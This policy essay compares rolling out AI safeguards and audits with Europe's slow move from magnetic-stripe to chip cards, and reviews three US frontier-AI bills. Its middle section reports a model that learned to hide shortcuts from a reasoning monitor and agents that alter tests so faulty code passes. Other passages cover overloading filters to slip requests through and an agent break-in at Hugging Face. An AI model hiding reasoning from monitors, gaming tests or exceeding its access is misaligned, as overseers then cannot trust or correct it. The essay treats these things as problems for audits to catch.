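The nearest equivalent to counting chip cards would be to count the models that have a safeguard. Suppose a developer sells ten models and has put the new filter on nine of them. If the tenth handles half of all requests, coverage is 90 percent by model but at most 50 percent by request. As with cards, the count of actual use is more informative. What to count depends on the safeguard:

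- **Misuse filters:** the share of requests that the filter checked before the answer reached the user.
- **Monitoring of agents:** the share of commands that the monitor checked before they ran.
- **Protection of model weights:** the number of stored copies outside the protected servers. A percentage would be little use here, because a thief needs only one copy.
- **Testing before release:** the share of models in use, including those that only staff can use, that passed the tests first.

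An auditor could check the figure for filters against the developer's billing records. The developer charges most business customers by use, so it has good reason to keep those records complete. The auditor would pick 1,000 requests at random from the bills and look for each one in the filter's log. If 40 were missing, coverage would be about 96 percent, give or take one percentage point. The auditor would need only the time and number of each request, so customers' text could stay private. Free accounts and the company's own staff produce no bills, so the auditor would have to use the logs of the computers that run the models to check their requests.

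These figures show whether a filter checked a request, but not whether it made the right decision. To test its decisions, auditors could open ordinary accounts under other names and send requests that the filter should block. A developer could not easily give them special treatment without knowing which accounts were theirs. This method needs no cooperation from the developer, so it would also work on companies outside the agreement. It can't reveal anything about stored weights or about models that the company keeps to itself.

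### Who the auditors work for

Each company in the White House Accord hires its own auditor, and an auditor that gives a client a failing result may not be hired again. Anthropic has suggested a partial solution in a draft bill that it has shown to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found certain kinds of imminent risk would have to report them to the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

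That would rule out a bonus for a good result, but a developer could presumably still choose a milder evaluator the following year. It would be safer if the department assigned the evaluators, or if a developer had to keep the same one for a fixed term.

Government testers don't depend on the developer for their income. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a policy blueprint, points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a private industry built from nothing. It also warns that a requirement to assess every new model is only as effective as the agency responsible for it. In the United States, that would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, which would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier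 release.

Auditors also need enough access. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, published in September, Adam Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, backed placing independent monitors inside AI companies. He wants a law to require them at every company. A monitor based at the company could see unreleased models and check that staff had repaired a fault, which would be difficult on an annual visit. After a few years the monitor might start to feel like a colleague, so some rotation would be sensible.

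Even a well-placed auditor cannot calculate coverage without a list of what the controls should cover. The Accord's internal controls must cover certain "critical areas", but the companies and the government had not fully defined these by 3 December, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

### When a good figure misleads

Suppose three developers handle 50, 30 and 20 percent of all requests, and their filters cover 100, 90 and 0 percent of the requests they receive. Average coverage, weighted by their shares, is 77 percent (0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0). This average describes a typical user well, but somebody who wants instructions for a virus can seek out the unprotected 23 percent, most simply by opening an account with the third developer.

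The second developer's gap may matter too, depending on its cause. If the filter skips one request in ten at random because of heavy traffic, an attacker who asks ten times has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one request past it (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). If the skipped requests all come from a few approved laboratories, the attacker would first have to get into one of their accounts.

| Situation | Average coverage | Lowest coverage at any developer |
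|---|---|---|
| At the start | 77% | 0% |
| Second developer reaches 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Third developer reaches 50% instead | 87% | 50% |
| Third developer reaches 90% instead | 95% | 90% |

The average rises in the second row, but an attacker can still go to the third developer. The auditors should therefore publish each developer's figure by name and give the lowest one as much prominence as the average. The ECB's figures were for whole countries, so a slow bank could go unnoticed, but there are so few frontier developers that there is little reason to group them.

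The lowest figure can exaggerate the danger if the unprotected model is too weak to help with a virus, so the count should leave out models below the agreed capability threshold.

A figure can also improve because a model has learned to avoid detection. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can search this text for signs that the model is taking a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

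Anyone who counted only the open mentions would have reported great progress. Google cites this to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A joint standard could include the same rule and require auditors to check what the model did as well as what it wrote. For an agent that writes software, auditors could look for tests it had deleted or altered to make a faulty program pass.

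### Why chip cards kept their stripes

European banks kept the stripe mainly so that customers could use their cards abroad. A card without one would have been useless in most American shops in 2010. Some banks also needed it at home because customers used it to enter the self-service areas of branches.

In October 2010 the ECB proposed that from 2012 all new cards in SEPA should be "chip-only" by default. A bank that still needed the stripe to open its doors could keep it, but without payment data. Customers travelling to a country without chip terminals could ask for a card with a working stripe, perhaps as a second card. This would have let travellers use the stripe without putting other customers at risk.

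Banks did not widely adopt the proposal. Most cards still had a stripe in 2025, years after American shops had largely switched to chips, which removed the main reason for keeping it. The ECB had only recommended the change, and a bank that made it alone risked complaints from customers whose cards failed on holiday.

Visa Europe offered a debit card, V Pay, that worked only where shops and cash machines could read the chip. Merchants in France and Greece began to accept it in 2005. Some banks added a second Visa brand so that customers could also pay outside Europe, and from 2019 Visa gradually replaced V Pay with its ordinary debit card. In 2021 Mastercard announced that none of its new credit or debit cards would have a magnetic stripe from 2029 and that the last striped cards would disappear by 2033, more than two decades after the EPC's deadline for the chip.

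### The old methods in AI

Older models are the closest counterpart to the magnetic stripe. Businesses build software around a particular model and may need months to test a replacement, so developers keep old versions on sale. A misuse filter usually runs separately from the model, so a developer can often put a new filter in front of an old model, which is much easier than replacing a card. Where that isn't possible, the developer should announce a retirement date as soon as it signs the agreement, so that customers get as much notice as it does. Models too weak to be dangerous could stay on sale.

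Some customers have exemptions from the filter. A security company may have permission to ask for attack code, and a vaccine laboratory may need answers that the filter would block for other people. An arrangement based on the ECB's idea of a magnetic stripe on request would suit these customers. The developer would keep the filter on by default and relax it for a named customer, for a stated purpose and until a set date. Exemptions that renew automatically could last as long as the magnetic stripe has. The developer would also tell the auditor how many exemptions it had granted and how much use they accounted for.

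A filter can also crash or fall behind when traffic is heavy. If the developer then lets requests through unchecked, it is acting like a shop terminal that accepts the stripe when it can't read the chip. An attacker might overload the filter on purpose to cause this, much as criminals damage the chips on counterfeit cards. The standard could forbid unchecked requests, but blocking all requests while the filter is down would also cut off hospitals and other legitimate customers. Developers could instead switch everyone to a less capable model until the filter is working again.

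A cloud company may also resell the same model with different settings. The developer can require the reseller by contract to use the filter and to let auditors count its requests. The developer also needs to find any forgotten copies of the weights on backup drives and either delete them or move them to protected servers.

No deadline can end the use of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A card issuer can decline a magnetic-stripe payment from even the oldest card because it has to approve each payment, but the developer of an open-weight model never sees users' requests. The developer can stop offering the weights, but other people will still have copies, so any safeguard has to be in place before the weights are published.

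An agreement should set two dates for models that stay on developers' servers. On the first, every developer would stop introducing models without the safeguard. On the second, perhaps six months later, they would also stop running unprotected models above the capability threshold.

### What follows a missed date

Publicity is the easiest response to arrange, since an auditor only has to publish who passed. The White House Accord has no penalties, so it depends heavily on publicity. But of the commitments Stan lists, the companies have promised to announce only the roadmap for technical controls, so the public might not hear if a company failed to hire an auditor.

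The members could also exclude a late developer from the group, but this might suit the developer, which would escape the standard while its rivals remained bound by it. Withdrawing a certificate that large customers ask for would be a stronger deterrent, and safer under competition law than an organised boycott.

Charges for delay would need new contracts, because AI has no equivalent of a card scheme to impose them. A bank that uses an AI agent could withhold a tenth of its monthly fee until the developer passes the audit. Alternatively, each developer could deposit $120 million with the neutral convenor in advance and lose $10 million for every month of delay. Nobody would have to prove that the delay had caused harm. The developers would need legal advice before setting such a charge together. The charge would also have to be large enough to outweigh the sales they could gain by waiting.

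A law can bind companies that never joined a voluntary agreement, and the EU needed a law to move banks to the new credit transfers and direct debits. California's SB 53 could already make a voluntary date partly enforceable. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer wrote the common date into its framework, the state's attorney general could sue it for missing the date. But the developer could amend the framework beforehand if it published its reasons, and $1 million is a small sum for companies of this size.

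Governments can also use laws they passed for other purposes. The Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to a July 2026 statement from Rep. Lieu's office. The office called this an awkward use of the law and promoted a bill that would require a guaranteed way to shut models down.

### Three bills in Congress

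By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would not override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
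|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Stage | Revised bill | New bill | Discussion draft |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main rule | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal use or release |

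*Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act on 23 July as a bipartisan bill with four cosponsors. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking. The July version applied to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and placed those that spent the most on AI in higher tiers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A threshold based on training calculations is easy to audit, but it could miss a company that trained an equally dangerous model with fewer of them.

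Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The Act's licensing rule could put the most direct pressure on a late developer. If the regulator made the safeguard a condition of approval, the developer could not sell its new model until it complied. But the rule would do little about models used only inside the company, which the SAFE AI Act would cover.

The SAFE AI Act would also impose civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The act would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, so the companies would not have to agree on a pace among themselves.

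Of the three, Hashim and colleagues describe a liability rule only for the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The rule would probably cover a break-in like the one by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, but it might not cover a criminal's deliberate use of a model to attack a hospital. Unlike the card industry's liability shift, it does not appear to depend on whether the developer had adopted a particular safeguard, so adopting one would save the developer money only if it prevented accidents.

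Most of the SAFE AI measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, most of its rules would start in September 2028. Over those 18 months, models would become able to complete hacking tasks about 14 times as long, at the faster of AISI's two estimated rates.

Anthropic's draft would give the government much less power to block a model. The government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. A delay of a few months in adding a filter would be unlikely to meet that test.
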